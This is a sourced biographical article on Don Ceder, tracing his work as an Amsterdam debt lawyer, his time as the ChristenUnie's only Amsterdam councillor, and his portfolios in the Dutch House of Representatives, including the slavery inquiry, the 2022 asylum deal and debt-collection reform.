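# Don Ceder: from Amsterdam lawyer to ChristenUnie member of the Dutch House of Representatives

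## Legal training and debt cases in Amsterdam, 2007 to 2021

Don Ceder, born in Amsterdam on 20 October 1989, is a Dutch lawyer and politician who has sat in the House of Representatives since 31 March 2021 for the ChristenUnie (Christian Union), a small Christian party. He was still a member in December 2026, when he confirmed that a choir of parliamentarians would sing carols outside the House on 15 December (Drimble, *Koor van Kamerleden gaat voor kamergebouw kerstliedjes zingen*, 4 December 2026). Before he entered the House, he ran his own law practice in Amsterdam, mainly for people in debt, and from 2018 he also sat on the city council.

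The House (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected lower house of the Dutch parliament and has 150 seats. Each party submits a ranked list of candidates, and a voter chooses one name on one list. The party's total vote decides how many seats it gets, and those seats normally go to candidates in list order. However, a candidate who personally receives enough votes, known as preference votes, can take one of the party's seats regardless of list position.

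The ChristenUnie won three seats in 2025. Mirjam Bikker leads its group in the House, according to HP/De Tijd's *De ChristenUnie domineert de parlementaire top* (2026). The three members have to cover everything that comes before parliament, so each is the group's spokesman on many subjects, which together form that member's portfolio. A member who wants something from the government can propose a motion, a short text in which the House asks the government to act or states an opinion. Even a motion that wins a majority is not a law, and the government can decline to carry it out.

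### Anti-Incasso

Ceder began studying law at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam at 17 and took his master's degree in 2013. In *Interview met Don Ceder*, published by the Christian broadcaster EO during his 2018 council campaign, he said he chose law partly because of the poverty he had seen growing up in Amsterdam-Zuidoost and partly because of his church's work with homeless people and addicts. He wanted to become an *advocaat*, a lawyer admitted to the bar. But traineeships were scarce at the end of 2013, Joris Rietbroek wrote in his March 2016 interview with Ceder for Advocatie, a news site for the Dutch legal profession.

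In January 2014 Don Ceder and his cousin Calvin Ceder founded Anti-Incasso (*incasso* is Dutch for debt collection), a firm that gave legal advice to consumers facing unlawful collection claims. Don Ceder told Rietbroek that he had met such people as a student and wanted some work experience before applying to the bar.

The claims at issue usually began with a real bill that a consumer had not paid. A creditor can pass such a bill to a collection agency or to a bailiff, an officer who serves court papers and enforces judgments but also collects debts for clients. The collector then adds its own costs to the principal, the original debt. Under Dutch law, creditors must keep these costs to fixed amounts on a statutory scale, as the minister for legal protection confirmed in an answer to the Tweede Kamer (2018), and the maximum is binding when the debtor is a consumer. Anything above it is unlawful,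 even if the consumer owes the principal. According to Ceder, the firm regularly saw collection agencies, and even bailiffs, exceed the limit.

Other sources give this some support. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer in its 2013–2014 session, the government cited a survey in which only six in ten collection organisations had payment terms that complied with the law. Four years later, two Socialist Party members were still asking about overcharges of up to 500 euros. One count suggests a much smaller problem among bailiffs. In a disciplinary case before the bailiffs' tribunal, the Kamer voor gerechtsdeurwaarders (2014), inspectors had analysed about 15,000 files and found wrongly charged collection costs in 183, a little over one per cent. The bailiffs had collected the money in 39 of those. The count covers only the bailiffs in that case. A minister told the Tweede Kamer that consumer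 debts up for collection came to 5 billion euros in 2014, and in a market of that size even a low error rate affects many people.

Anti-Incasso got attention quickly. The television programme RTL Boulevard ran an item on it, Ceder was a guest on Jeroen Pauw's talk show, and the work earned him a nomination for Amsterdammer of the Year 2014. He also credited the firm's talks with politicians and the consumer and markets authority with helping to bring about a bill, pending in 2016, for better enforcement of the rules. That is his own estimate, and members of the House were already questioning the government about collection costs in the parliamentary session in which the firm opened. His cousin took over the firm when Ceder left for the bar. Ceder was still asking questions about debt collection in November 2025, on debts from the payment service Klarna (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

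### A trainee with his own office

A new Dutch *advocaat* must practise for the first years under a *patroon*, a supervising lawyer. Most trainees do this as employees of a firm, but the bar's rules also allow a *stagiaire-ondernemer* (trainee-entrepreneur). The Nederlandse orde van advocaten's *Verordening op de advocatuur* (2014) defines this as a trainee who practises at his own risk and for his own account. The bar adopted the regulation that December, less than three months before Ceder took his oath.

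Most of the conditions concern money and supervision. The local bar council must approve both the traineeship and the supervisor, and must refuse a supervisor with less than seven years on the register. The trainee needs a credit facility or enough capital to cover the costs of the practice plus a year's gross minimum wage. At least twice a year he sends the council a balance sheet and a profit and loss account, signed by the supervisor to show he has seen them. The supervisor reports on the traineeship every six months, instead of the yearly report required for a trainee employed at the supervisor's own office. The trainee may accept only cases that his office can handle properly. Like any other trainee, he must have appeared in five contested proceedings and drafted ten procedural documents by the end of the traineeship.

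The trainee must document much of this before asking to be sworn in. The Nederlandse orde van advocaten's application form, *Formulier verzoek tot goedkeuring stage en patroon stagiaire-ondernemer*, requires a business plan, a supervision plan, proof of credit, a lease for the length of the traineeship, quotes or policies for disability and liability insurance, and an arrangement for cover during absences.

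Ceder took the oath on 25 February 2015 and opened Ceder Advocatuur on 1 March, working from the office of his supervisor, Charles van Dam. He said that at 25 he was the youngest trainee with his own practice in the Amsterdam district.

He has given two explanations for setting up on his own. In 2016 he told Rietbroek that he had applied for traineeships several times and soon saw how hard it was to get one, despite his experience and the nomination. He had also come to like running a business. Two years later he presented it to EO much more as a choice. He said that large firms took little notice of people whom wrongful charges drove deeper into debt, that he did not see himself working on the Zuidas, Amsterdam's business district, and that he wanted to decide for himself whom to help. Both explanations can be true, but the first is closer to the events and he gave the second while leading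 a campaign, so the failed applications probably deserve more weight than the later account gives them.

Rietbroek asked Ceder, whose father is Surinamese and whose mother is Ghanaian, whether his background had played a part. Ceder said he was not sure and did not want to attribute it to discrimination straight away, although he noted that more than 95 per cent of Dutch lawyers were of native Dutch origin. He argued that it is easier to get in for someone whose parents or close circle include lawyers, whereas he had belonged to no student society and had spoken to a lawyer only a handful of times. He also thought that recruiters unconsciously pick applicants they can identify with, and admitted that he too found it easier to chat with a Surinamese client. He hoped to take on trainees himself one day.

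Most clients came by word of mouth, and his reputation from Anti-Incasso helped. In the first year he did everything himself, and learned that he should pay someone else to do the administration. He took cases in many areas of law to find out where to specialise. He said he pleaded best when a client stood to lose something essential, for instance in a custody dispute or a threatened eviction. He told Rietbroek in a second interview that by late 2016 he was reaching his limit and hoped to hire a legal assistant.

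### The first court case

Ceder described his first court case to Ronne Theunis for Advocatie's series on lawyers' first pleadings. His client had been quarrelling for years with her health insurer, which said she owed a great deal, although she said she had paid every bill. The insurer had already won a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not contest the claim.

Default judgments matter a good deal in debt collection. According to *Doubling down on debt*, a University of Amsterdam paper on Dutch debt law, consumers hardly ever contested money claims, and for a long time courts approved them without examining their substance. Judges have since ended that practice by applying European consumer law on their own initiative. A debtor can fight a default judgment by filing an objection (*verzet*), which brings the case before the judge. Ceder filed one for his client.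 Her records were a mess, so he first spent a lot of time putting her payments in order.

Ceder argued aggressively at the hearing, too aggressively by his own later judgement. He said that his client had no arrears and that the insurer had grossly violated her interests by suing her. The insurer's experienced lawyer, who had brought a thick file, then explained that she had paid various sums but had many other old bills outstanding. The insurer had applied her payments to those bills without her knowledge, so the bills in this case were still unpaid. Ceder began to doubt his client's story, and the judge asked him questions he could not readily answer.

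The judge was no easier on the insurer. Its side conceded that some of the payments belonged to this claim and that it had not been clear about where the money went. It also could not say exactly how much was still owed, so the judge sent both parties into the corridor to negotiate. They compared their records and struck off items until they agreed on a figure. The principal fell by a few hundred euros, and the collection costs fell with it.

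The client did owe money, but not the amount the insurer claimed, and nobody had worked out the correct figure until the two sets of records were compared. Ceder told Theunis that the case had led him to contact the other side much earlier, before forming an opinion, so that he could tell a client exactly what the claim related to. He had also found that many of these disputes come from bad communication rather than abuse of power, though keeping years of records in order is far harder for a private person than for a large organisation. The Dutch House of Representatives' official biography, *Don Ceder*, describes the same lesson, that every story has two sides, as the main thing his job taught him.

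### Recognition, the civil registry and the benefits scandal

In January 2018 Forbes put Ceder on its European "30 Under 30" list in the category Law and Policy. Advocatie reported that he was the only Dutch lawyer on the list and had earned the place through his work on debt, both representing clients in court and seeking changes in policy. Ceder called the listing nice but pointed out that the number of households with long-term debts was rising. He wanted a reform that would also cover the government's role as a creditor. In 2019 he was nominated for a Dutch legal award for young talent.

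In his best-known case of that year, Ceder represented a young woman who regretted an abortion at 14 weeks and wanted to register the child in the Personal Records Database, the Dutch civil registry. A change in the law in February 2019 had allowed parents to register stillborn children there. The advocacy site Women of Grace reports in *Dutch Law Recognizes Aborted Babies as Legal Persons* that Ceder found nothing in the new rules about the cause of death or the length of the pregnancy. The city of Amsterdam granted the request. Ceder told the newspaper Reformatorisch Dagblad that he hoped stories like hers would make room for people to reconsider abortion.

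That headline overstates the legal effect. Ceder won what his client asked for, but the law on abortion did not change. Two ChristenUnie members of the House asked the government about the case, and State Secretary Knops confirmed Ceder's reading that July in the answer to the Tweede Kamer (2019). Parliament had not explicitly discussed abortion when it changed the law on registration, but the drafters had deliberately set no conditions on the moment or circumstances of the birth, so registration after an abortion was possible. Knops added that the entry had no legal implications and that the cabinet saw no reason to open a public debate on when a human life begins.

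By then he was also acting for parents in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits. According to Herstel Toeslagen, the government's recovery service, the tax authority stopped benefits for all parents registered with a particular childcare organisation before checking them. The parents then had to send in information, which officials lost or did not process properly, and those who objected waited a very long time for a reply. In 2020 the tax authority also admitted singling out 11,000 people for extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

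Ceder represented more than 15 of these parents. In December 2020, after a damning parliamentary report, the cabinet promised each affected family 30,000 euros, with more for those who had lost more. Some 9,000 families were then eligible. Ceder said the damage went far beyond the benefit itself, since some people had lost their homes and run up other debts, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit scandal victims to get €30,000 compensation* (2020). Money paid to people in debt can also go straight to their creditors. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that month, the tax office had to waive what the first 470 parents still owed so that it would not immediately take the compensation back, as DutchNews' *Parents accused of child benefit ‘fraud’ receive €30,000 each* (2021) reported.

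Ceder had been taking fewer cases since 2019 because of his work on the council. When the ChristenUnie gave him fourth place on its list for the 2021 election, he told Advocatie that a full-time seat and an independent practice seemed incompatible to him, and that he would probably give up the law "with pain in my heart". He hoped to do something in the House for the legal profession and for easy access to legal aid. His official biography now describes his practice in the past tense. According to the biography, he moved into politics because his legal work had shown him that helping people one at a time was not enough without a critical look at the policies and laws behind their problems.

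## The Amsterdam council and the elections to the House

### First candidacies

Ceder first stood for office in March 2014, two months after he and his cousin founded Anti-Incasso. He was third on the ChristenUnie's list for the Amsterdam city council. The party had never held a seat there and fell 162 votes short of one, as he later told EO. Rietbroek wrote that Ceder ended up just outside the council, but this overstates how close he came, because a single seat would normally have gone to the first name on the list.

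A year later he stood second on a joint list of the ChristenUnie and the SGP, a smaller orthodox Protestant party, for the provincial council of North Holland. The list won one seat, which went to someone else. Ceder instead served from 26 May 2015 to 12 September 2018 as a duo committee member, an unelected party representative who may speak in the council's committees but has no vote in the council. He never won a seat there, although the Dutch title Rietbroek uses for the role, *duo-Statenlid*, suggests membership of the council.

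The party asked him to run in the House election of March 2017. He told Rietbroek that he thought about it for a long time and agreed for the same reason he had become a lawyer, to stand up for people who need it. He said that party programmes come and go, and that he was drawn to the ChristenUnie by its view of people and society. He wanted to work on the government's role as a creditor and on the cuts to legal aid, which were making the courts inaccessible to more and more people. He had also asked the Amsterdam bar what would happen to his traineeship if he won a seat. The bar thought a solution could be found and advised him to concentrate on his practice until the election.

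The party put Ceder seventh on its list. That looked promising, since polls gave the party six to eight seats, but it won five. He received 8,276 votes, less than half of what he needed to take a seat on preference votes. The party joined the new government, and its sixth candidate, Stieneke van der Graaf, later moved up into the House, which left Ceder next in line.

### The party's only councillor

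In 2018 Ceder led the ChristenUnie list in Amsterdam. He told EO that his legal work sometimes felt like mopping the floor with the tap running, and that he hoped to use that work to shape policy for vulnerable people in general. He thought the party could win its first seat because its Amsterdam vote in the 2017 national election would have been enough for one. The ChristenUnie won the seat on 21 March 2018, and Ceder took it up on 29 March, aged 28, as the youngest member of the council. He was the party's only councillor and held the title of group leader. By September he had given up his provincial role because of the workload.

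In his foreword to the party's programme, *#OnsAmsterdam* (de Snoo, de Bruine and Fritschij, 2017), Ceder wrote that the solutions to many of the city's problems lay with its residents. He argued that churches, mosques, synagogues and cooperatives already provided care to tens of thousands of people every week, and that the city should treat them much more as partners.

The council has 45 seats, so Ceder needed 22 other votes to pass a proposal. Five days after the election, Ceder (2018) wrote to the negotiator exploring possible coalitions that voters had produced a fragmented council of 12 parties. He asked the coalition and the opposition to allow each other some successes. He stated no preference for any coalition and listed the subjects he wanted the new city executive to take up. He began with debt, asking for better guidance for people in debt, fair collection by the city itself and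 financial education. The other subjects included unequal chances in schools, discrimination in the labour market, the safety of the Jewish community and human trafficking.

A councillor in his position can speak, ask questions, submit proposals and look for allies who bring more votes. Ceder found an ally in Diederik Boomsma, who led the Christian Democratic (CDA) group. In *Waardig ouder worden*, a joint proposal on ageing with dignity, they asked for more places where older people could meet. They also wanted the city to ask older people what a dignified old age meant to them, rather than decide this for them.

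### Children without papers

Ceder worked on two questions about children without residence papers, one of which was whether they could stay in the country. In September 2018 the state was about to deport Howick and Lili, aged 13 and 12, to Armenia after ten years in the Netherlands, but State Secretary Mark Harbers let them stay at the last minute. According to Liberties' *Amsterdam Calls for Children's Pardon*, the case prompted the city council to call for a children's pardon, which would let child asylum seekers stay if they had lived in the country for more than five years. Ceder was one of the councillors who argued for the pardon, and a majority agreed.

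The council could only ask Mayor Femke Halsema to put the request to Harbers, who made the decision. That same month, the director of UNICEF in the Netherlands, Laszlo (2018), counted 52 municipalities, including Utrecht and Rotterdam, that had passed a motion for a more generous pardon.

The national coalition parties reached a compromise in January 2019. The government would reassess all 700 children who had settled in the country without a permit, and expected about 90 per cent of them to be allowed to stay, according to NL Times' *Coalition parties reach compromise on children's pardon* (2019). It would then abolish the pardon. The ChristenUnie was part of that coalition, so its negotiators in The Hague probably did more for these children than its one councillor in Amsterdam could, though the municipal motions did put pressure on the government from outside.

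In December 2018 Ceder argued that children without a national identity number should also be able to do an internship and have a city pass, which gives residents on low incomes discounts and free activities. According to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Rondetafelgesprek rechten van in NL verblijvende kinderen zonder verblijfsvergunning*, the city executive regards undocumented children as Amsterdammers but holds that the cabinet and the ministries are responsible for how the immigration and welfare rules apply to them. The *Informatiesheet ongedocumenteerden Amsterdam* (2021) explains that by September 2021 undocumented residents in general had limited access to municipal services.

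At least part of what Ceder wanted was still missing when he left the council. In its programme for the 2022 council election, ChristenUnie Amsterdam asked the city to help young people without an identity number enrol in colleges and universities and to take out a collective insurance policy for their internships. In an interview with de Windt (2021), *Don Ceder, no 4 ChristenUnie*, Ceder said that these children go to school and have their lives in the Netherlands, but lose every opportunity at 18 because they lack the right papers. He thought the House paid too little attention to them. As a member of the House, Ceder (2023), in *Motie van het lid Ceder*, asked the government for an independent study of how many people were in this position and what could be done for them.

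### Brothel windows, a shelter and an apology

Ceder was in a clear minority on prostitution. In July 2019 Halsema presented four options for the red-light district, where sex workers sit behind street windows. According to Euronews (2019), they ranged from closing the curtains to block the view from the street to closing the window brothels altogether. Ceder called for all the window brothels to close. In an interview that October he said that thousands of men a day judged the women behind the glass as "too fat, too short, too black, not pretty enough", and asked whether that was the feminism society was striving for. He acknowledged that the women caused no nuisance, but thought that the trade attracted crime.

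According to NL Times' *A'dam could relocate prostitution outside Red Light District* (2019), most parties in the council debate accepted new workplaces for sex workers elsewhere in the city and disagreed mainly about the number. GroenLinks, D66 and Bij1 wanted more workplaces, while the Socialist Party and Forum for Democracy wanted fewer windows. Only the CDA and a party for older people shared Ceder's wish to close every brothel. A majority also asked Halsema to find out whether sex workers could recruit clients online or receive them at home, neither of which the city allowed. Cost was another obstacle to closing windows, since Halsema expected that compensation to owners could run to hundreds of millions of euros.

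The ChristenUnie's 2022 programme is more modest on this point, proposing that the city let the windows die out and allow no new ones. The party opposed an "erotic centre", a building for sex work outside the district, but apparently expected to lose the vote, as it also listed conditions in case a majority wanted one, among them a door policy, checks on money flows and a say for residents in the location.

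Ceder had also proposed a homeless shelter that stays open 24 hours a day. In its 2018 programme, his party had already promised that nobody would sleep on the street against their will, but it asked for round-the-clock places only for mothers with young children and wanted shelter in general to be short-term and basic. Four years later the party demanded 24-hour shelter for undocumented people. For other homeless people it asked for enough places and for Housing First, an approach that begins by giving someone a home. The party did not list a shelter among its achievements.

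The party did list two others, writing that it had "forced" a ban on nitrous oxide, a gas people inhale as a drug, and had introduced an annual week against human trafficking. A single councillor cannot pass a ban alone in a council of 45, so the first claim leaves out the parties that must have voted with Ceder.

In June 2019, Ceder was in the majority when seven parties with 31 seats between them backed a formal apology for Amsterdam's part in the slave trade, according to DutchNews.nl's *Amsterdam council votes to apologise for slave-trading past* (2019). The city had owned a third of the Society of Suriname, which ran that colony for a century. Ceder said the decision should have come much earlier. His vote made no difference to the outcome, but the motion had support from a Christian party as well as from the left and the liberals. The executive wanted a year of research first, so that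 the city would know exactly what it was apologising for. Halsema made the apology in July 2021, after Ceder had left for the House.

He seems to have taken a lesson about majorities with him. He told de Windt that politics is a craft as well as a matter of saying what you stand for, and that a member who never persuades a majority produces only words. Persuading one, he said, took listening, good timing and often patience.

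### The seat he turned down

Ceder could have entered the House two years earlier. Van der Graaf was due to go on maternity leave in March 2019, and the party asked him to replace her temporarily, but he declined. He later told Advocatie that he was working on several large files in Amsterdam at the time and had deliberately chosen the city. He also thought it improper to leave the council within a year of his election, and did not want to burden a successor with his unfinished work.

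That explanation is plausible. He was the party's first councillor in Amsterdam and its only one, so no fellow councillor could have taken over, and the seat in The Hague was temporary. He did appear on two other candidate lists that year, in ninth place for the provincial council and 29th for the European Parliament, but he could hardly expect to win a seat from either position.

By the autumn of 2020, Ceder felt he could also be useful nationally, and he accepted fourth place on the party's list for the 2021 election. The party then held five seats, and polls again put it at six to eight. A month before the vote, De Windt congratulated him on a seat he was almost certain to win, and Ceder replied that there was still an election to go.

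### Abortion in the 2021 campaign

During that campaign Ceder defended the Dutch law that required a woman to wait five days between asking for an abortion and having one. A majority of the House already wanted to scrap the rule. NL Times' *ChristenUnie wants five-day mandatory reflection period before abortion* (2021) reported that he said in a YouTube interview that the wait should apply even after rape, "however painful that may be". He argued first that the decision concerns the protection of life as well as the woman. He also argued that a woman may be emotional or under pressure when she goes to a clinic, and that a few days' wait is an appropriate safeguard. A few months earlier he had called for a review of the 24-week limit for abortions, because some foetuses can survive outside the womb before then.

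Pia Dijkstra of D66, a liberal party that had just submitted a bill to abolish the waiting period, called his statement extremely indecent and disrespectful to women. Attje Kuiken of the Labour Party (PvdA) called it medieval. She said that women who have been raped deserve full support and that women are well able to decide about an abortion themselves. The director of the Humanist Union, Christa Compas, objected that the ChristenUnie's views undermined people's control over their own lives.

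Kuiken's point is strong against the argument about pressure, because a compulsory wait for every woman is a blunt way to protect the few who may be acting under duress. It does not address the argument about unborn life. If a foetus deserves protection for its own sake, how the woman became pregnant makes no difference, which explains why Ceder would not make an exception for rape. He and his critics disagreed about that premise, and a debate about a five-day wait could not settle it.

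The House voted 101 to 38 in February 2022 to abolish the fixed waiting period for abortions, according to The European Conservative's *Over Two-Thirds of MPs in Favor of Scrapping Reflection Period for Abortions*. The ChristenUnie voted against. The Senate followed in June, and a flexible period replaced the fixed one, according to Rutgers' *End of five-day legal reflection period for abortion in the Netherlands* (2022). In 2025 the ChristenUnie helped pass an SGP motion for a study of the effects of abolishing the waiting period, according to DutchNews.nl's *MPs vote down plan to compel women to state reasons for abortion* (2025).

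### Three elections to the House

Ceder won a House seat in March 2021 and again at both elections since. He left the Amsterdam council on 31 March 2021, the day he joined the House.

| Election | Place on the list | Votes for Ceder | Party's seats (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4 | 10,318 | 5 |
| 2023 | 3 | 11,213 | 3 |
| 2025 | 3 | 15,405 | 3 |

Ceder won his seat each time through his place on the party list. To win a seat on preference votes, a candidate needs a quarter of the electoral quota, which is the number of valid votes divided by the 150 seats. This was roughly 17,500 votes in each of these years, and Ceder never reached it.

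His personal vote still matters. In 2021 the party won one more seat than he needed, but since 2023 he has held the last of its three seats. Any candidate below him who had passed the threshold would have taken his seat. In 2025 he was about 2,000 votes short of the number that would have protected him from this.

Ceder has won more votes at every election since 2017, while the party has shrunk. The 2023 election followed the collapse of a four-party coalition, in which the ChristenUnie was the smallest party, over the right of asylum seekers to bring their families to the Netherlands. The ChristenUnie refused to give way on the issue, which by its count affected 5,000 of the previous year's 220,000 migrants, according to DutchNews.nl's interview with Ceder, *We're not against labour migration, but the balance has skewed* (2023). The party lost two of its five seats and went into opposition,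 where it has less power, as van der List observes in *Met God midden in de politiek* (2025).

In March 2026 Ceder was on the ballot in Amsterdam again, in seventh place on the ChristenUnie lists for both the city council and the district committee of Zuidoost, where he grew up. He received 836 votes for the council and 480 for the committee. The party won no council seats and one of the 11 committee seats. Dutch parties often put well-known members low on a local list to attract votes, and this was very probably why Ceder stood. He had started a new term in the House four months earlier, and seventh place gave him little chance of a seat, since the party had never had more than one councillor in the city.

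## Portfolios in the House since 2021

### Fourteen committees

In his first term, Ceder was the ChristenUnie's spokesperson on asylum and immigration, social affairs and employment, youth, foreign affairs, digital affairs, the history of slavery, anti-discrimination and kingdom relations (which concerns the Caribbean islands in the Kingdom). After the November 2023 election, he also took on defence, education, culture and science.

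The longer list probably resulted from the party's losses. When it had five House members, the party could divide the work more finely. *Verslag buitengewoon congres* (Plieger, 2022) records that before a party congress in October 2022, Ceder discussed purchasing power with party members, Pieter Grinwis discussed farming and nature, and Mirjam Bikker discussed health care. After the 2023 election, the party had only three House members.

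In the autumn of 2026 the Dutch House of Representatives listed Ceder on 14 committees, the same ones as in February 2025. Members use these committees to question ministers about one policy field at a time. Seven match his subjects: Asylum and Migration; Defence; Digital Affairs; Education, Culture and Science; Foreign Affairs; Kingdom Relations; and Social Affairs and Employment. Six others deal with justice and security, housing and planning, health care and welfare, climate policy, trade and development aid, and European affairs. The last is the Procedure Committee. Nobody can follow that many committees closely, and some of these seats probably just allow the party to speak when it needs to.

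Ceder's portfolios overlap. In *Vragen van de leden Ceder (ChristenUnie) en Heera Dijk (D66)*, Ceder and Dijk (2025) asked the ministers of foreign affairs and defence and the state secretary for kingdom relations about an American military operation in the Caribbean.

On foreign affairs, Ceder criticised a cabinet that included his own party for the lack of central leadership in the Dutch evacuation after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. The ChristenUnie strongly supports Israel, but he told DutchNews.nl in November 2023 that it was important to be a "critical friend". He had asked the foreign minister about settlers killing Palestinians on the West Bank. He also defended the Dutch abstention on a United Nations resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza, because he thought the votes after the Hamas attack had excused what Hamas did. Ceder is a second lieutenant in the army reserve and was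 a reservist before he entered the House. This gives him some experience for the defence portfolio, but it also means he scrutinises an organisation in which he serves.

In the same interview he called the transfer of youth care to municipalities a disaster, because they had received many duties and too little money. The cost of youth care had risen from 3.6 billion euros in 2015 to 5.6 billion in 2022, and one in eight young people received some form of it. Ceder also blamed some parents, who he thought wanted perfect children and treated ordinary difficulties as a medical problem. He argued that councils could keep more children at home if they received in advance what the state spends on taking children away from their families, and he expected this to save money.

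### An inquiry into slavery

Just over three months after entering the House, Ceder won a majority for an inquiry into the Dutch history of slavery. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Ceder c.s.*, Ceder, Van Dijk and colleagues (2021) followed a government advisory panel's report and asked for an independent national study of what had happened, on whose behalf and how. They wanted the results by January 2023 because that year would mark 150 years of actual freedom. The Netherlands had abolished slavery in 1863 but made most of the freed people in Suriname keep working under state supervision for another ten years.

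Ten members from ten groups signed the motion, and the House adopted it on 8 July 2021. The Tweede Kamer's record of that day's votes, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie en racisme*, helps to explain why Ceder succeeded. The House rejected a motion to call Dutch slavery a crime against humanity, which the ChristenUnie supported but its coalition partners VVD (a right-wing liberal party) and CDA did not. Salima Belhaj of D66 postponed the vote on her motion for a state apology. Ceder's motion for an inquiry asked for less than either of these, and the VVD and CDA voted for it. The SGP voted against it.

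The House passed two more of his joint proposals that day. One, with Ulysse Ellian of the VVD, was for a national coordinator against antisemitism to serve for at least two years. The other, with Stephan van Baarle of DENK, was for the government to measure more often how willing people are to report discrimination.

The inquiry finished in June 2023, five months later than the House had asked. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), interior minister Hanke Bruins Slot presented the book *Staat en Slavernij* (State and Slavery) as the government's answer to Ceder's motion. About forty authors from the Netherlands, Suriname and the Caribbean part of the Kingdom worked on it, under a steering group from four research and heritage institutes. Bruins Slot called its picture of the state's involvement confronting and very painful. The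 researchers also found that many descendants feel the effects of slavery today, and she wanted further research into how those effects arise.

Unlike Amsterdam, the government did not wait for the research before apologising on 19 December 2022, so the finished study cannot have influenced that decision. Bruins Slot wrote only that the findings underlined the importance of the apology. The study did provide a basis for the longer research programme that the government had promised as part of a 200 million euro package.

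The motion's final aim, a process to strengthen unity in the Kingdom, is much harder to assess. Two years later, members of the House still worried that some pupils might learn nothing about slavery at school, although the national curriculum goals included it. In a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Slavernijverleden* (2025), Ceder and five others proposed that the education inspectorate find out how schools teach the subject, and that the government subsidise organisations that help schools teach it.

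### The asylum deal

In the summer of 2022 the Dutch reception system for asylum seekers broke down. At worst, 700 people slept outside the application centre in Ter Apel, a village in the north. The coalition parties agreed on a package of measures, and Ceder represented the ChristenUnie in their talks. How much he shaped the terms is unclear. Plieger's minutes name only the minister Carola Schouten as a negotiator. Gert-Jan Segers, then the party's leader, said that its House members did not take part in the cabinet's talks but had rejected versions of the deal until they could just about accept it.

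The government promised more than 300 million euros for reception, 37,500 extra temporary homes, partly for refugees, and a law requiring municipalities to provide places for asylum seekers. But it also suspended family reunion, so relatives already allowed to join a refugee had to wait for suitable housing before they could travel. The suspension was to end by the end of 2023.

Many ChristenUnie members were unhappy with this and requested an extraordinary party congress, which about 400 people attended on 1 October. Cora Otter, a councillor from Ede and one of the initiators, said she did not doubt the group's intentions but was concerned about the result. Ceder admitted that the deal contained "rotten measures", including the one on family reunion. On balance he thought it was a step forward, because the most painful measures were temporary while the homes and the fairer distribution of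 asylum seekers would last.

His sharpest critic was Antonie Fountain, who argued that limiting family reunion violated human rights. Ceder replied that this argument was hard to maintain when the families would eventually be reunited. Fountain answered that postponing a human right violates it. Ceder had doubts about whether the measure was legal and wanted advice from the Council of State, which advises the government and is also the highest administrative court. But he added that if the state secretary said it was allowed, he trusted that it was.

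On 8 February 2023 the Council of State ruled that the measure had no basis in law, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief inzake de nareismaatregel*. The next day State Secretary Van der Burg (2023) announced in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* that he would drop it for good and that the waiting relatives could collect their visas. In *Motie van de leden Kröger en Piri*, Kröger and Piri (2023) pointed out that people had doubted the measure's legality from the start, and that it had caused needless suffering and legal costs. This criticism also applies to Ceder, who had seen the legal problem and still defended the deal before the legal question was settled.

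The rest of the deal came late. Ceder had told the congress that the measures had to be in force by early 2023 and called this a hard limit. At the next congress, in November, he said he saw the party's influence in the law to distribute asylum seekers, particularly in its small-scale reception, and still expected the law to start in January, according to the party's minutes (ChristenUnie, 2022). It took effect in February 2024, after the coalition had fallen.

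### Out of the coalition

At the October congress, Anil Kumar, a member from The Hague, asked how the party would prevent this compromise from becoming the starting point for the next one. Ceder answered that the deal was temporary and that the party was fighting with only five seats. In November, Segers promised the party would not negotiate about measures meant to make life harder for refugees.

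Kumar's worry proved justified within a year. In July 2023 the VVD, with support from the CDA, wanted to give people fleeing war a temporary status with fewer rights than people fleeing persecution. Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly asked for a two-year delay before the families of people fleeing war could join them, and possibly a quota (DutchNews.nl, 2023). The ChristenUnie and D66 objected, and the cabinet fell. Ceder told DutchNews.nl that the break became inevitable when the VVD put its own interests first. But the VVD had some reason to think family reunion was negotiable, because the ChristenUnie had accepted a delay the year before.

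The fall of the coalition changed what Ceder could do. While it governed, the coalition needed the ChristenUnie's five seats for a majority, so the party could block a plan or demand something in return before the House voted. The party then had to defend the result, including the parts it disliked. Segers had told the November congress that opposition members had an easier time because they could read out their election programme on every subject and vote as they wished, which he thought he might enjoy for a day.

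The cabinet stayed on as a caretaker until July 2024, when a government without the ChristenUnie took over. With his party outside the government, Ceder has since had to find a majority for everything he proposes. He can still submit motions, amendments and written questions, and the party can make other members take a public position by requesting a roll-call vote, in which each member votes by name. It did so in December 2025 for his amendment to a bill about criminalising illegal residence (Tweede Kamer). He has also kept asylum in his portfolio. In June 2026 he and Diederik van Dijk of the SGP asked about threats against Christian converts in asylum centres (*Vragen van de leden Ceder (ChristenUnie) en Diederik van Dijk (SGP)*, 2026).

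### Debt collection

In the House, Ceder continued to work on debt, the subject of his legal practice. In April 2022, he and Kat proposed in *Motie van de leden Ceder en Kat* that the government work out a maximum for the interest on consumer debts (Ceder and Kat, 2022). They noted that the interest could exceed the debt itself and that the law set no limit.

A year later he presented a broader plan. Many companies sell their unpaid bills to investors, who then try to collect the money. Ceder wanted to keep the original creditor responsible for how the money is collected, and to require collectors to check whether a debtor can pay at all. He also criticised buy-now-pay-later services. These let online shoppers pay after delivery, and the services make part of their profit from customers who pay late.

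Creditors could object that these duties make it more expensive to recover money they are owed. Ceder (2024), no longer defending a coalition's policies, argued in *Motie van het lid Ceder c.s.* that collection costs use up money the debtor could have spent on repayment, so high costs hurt the creditor too. In his view, collection agencies, bailiffs and debt buyers profit from perverse incentives in the law. The argument is strong for debtors who can pay only a little, but weaker for those who can pay and refuse, since some pressure may be the only way to make them pay.

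In 2024 the House told the cabinet to prepare a new debt collection system, Advocatie reported. It very probably did so by adopting this motion. Ceder then proposed that problem debts should go to court only in exceptional cases, and that collectors who sue unnecessarily should pay the costs of the case themselves. Members of the CDA, the SGP and the centrist party NSC co-signed his proposal.

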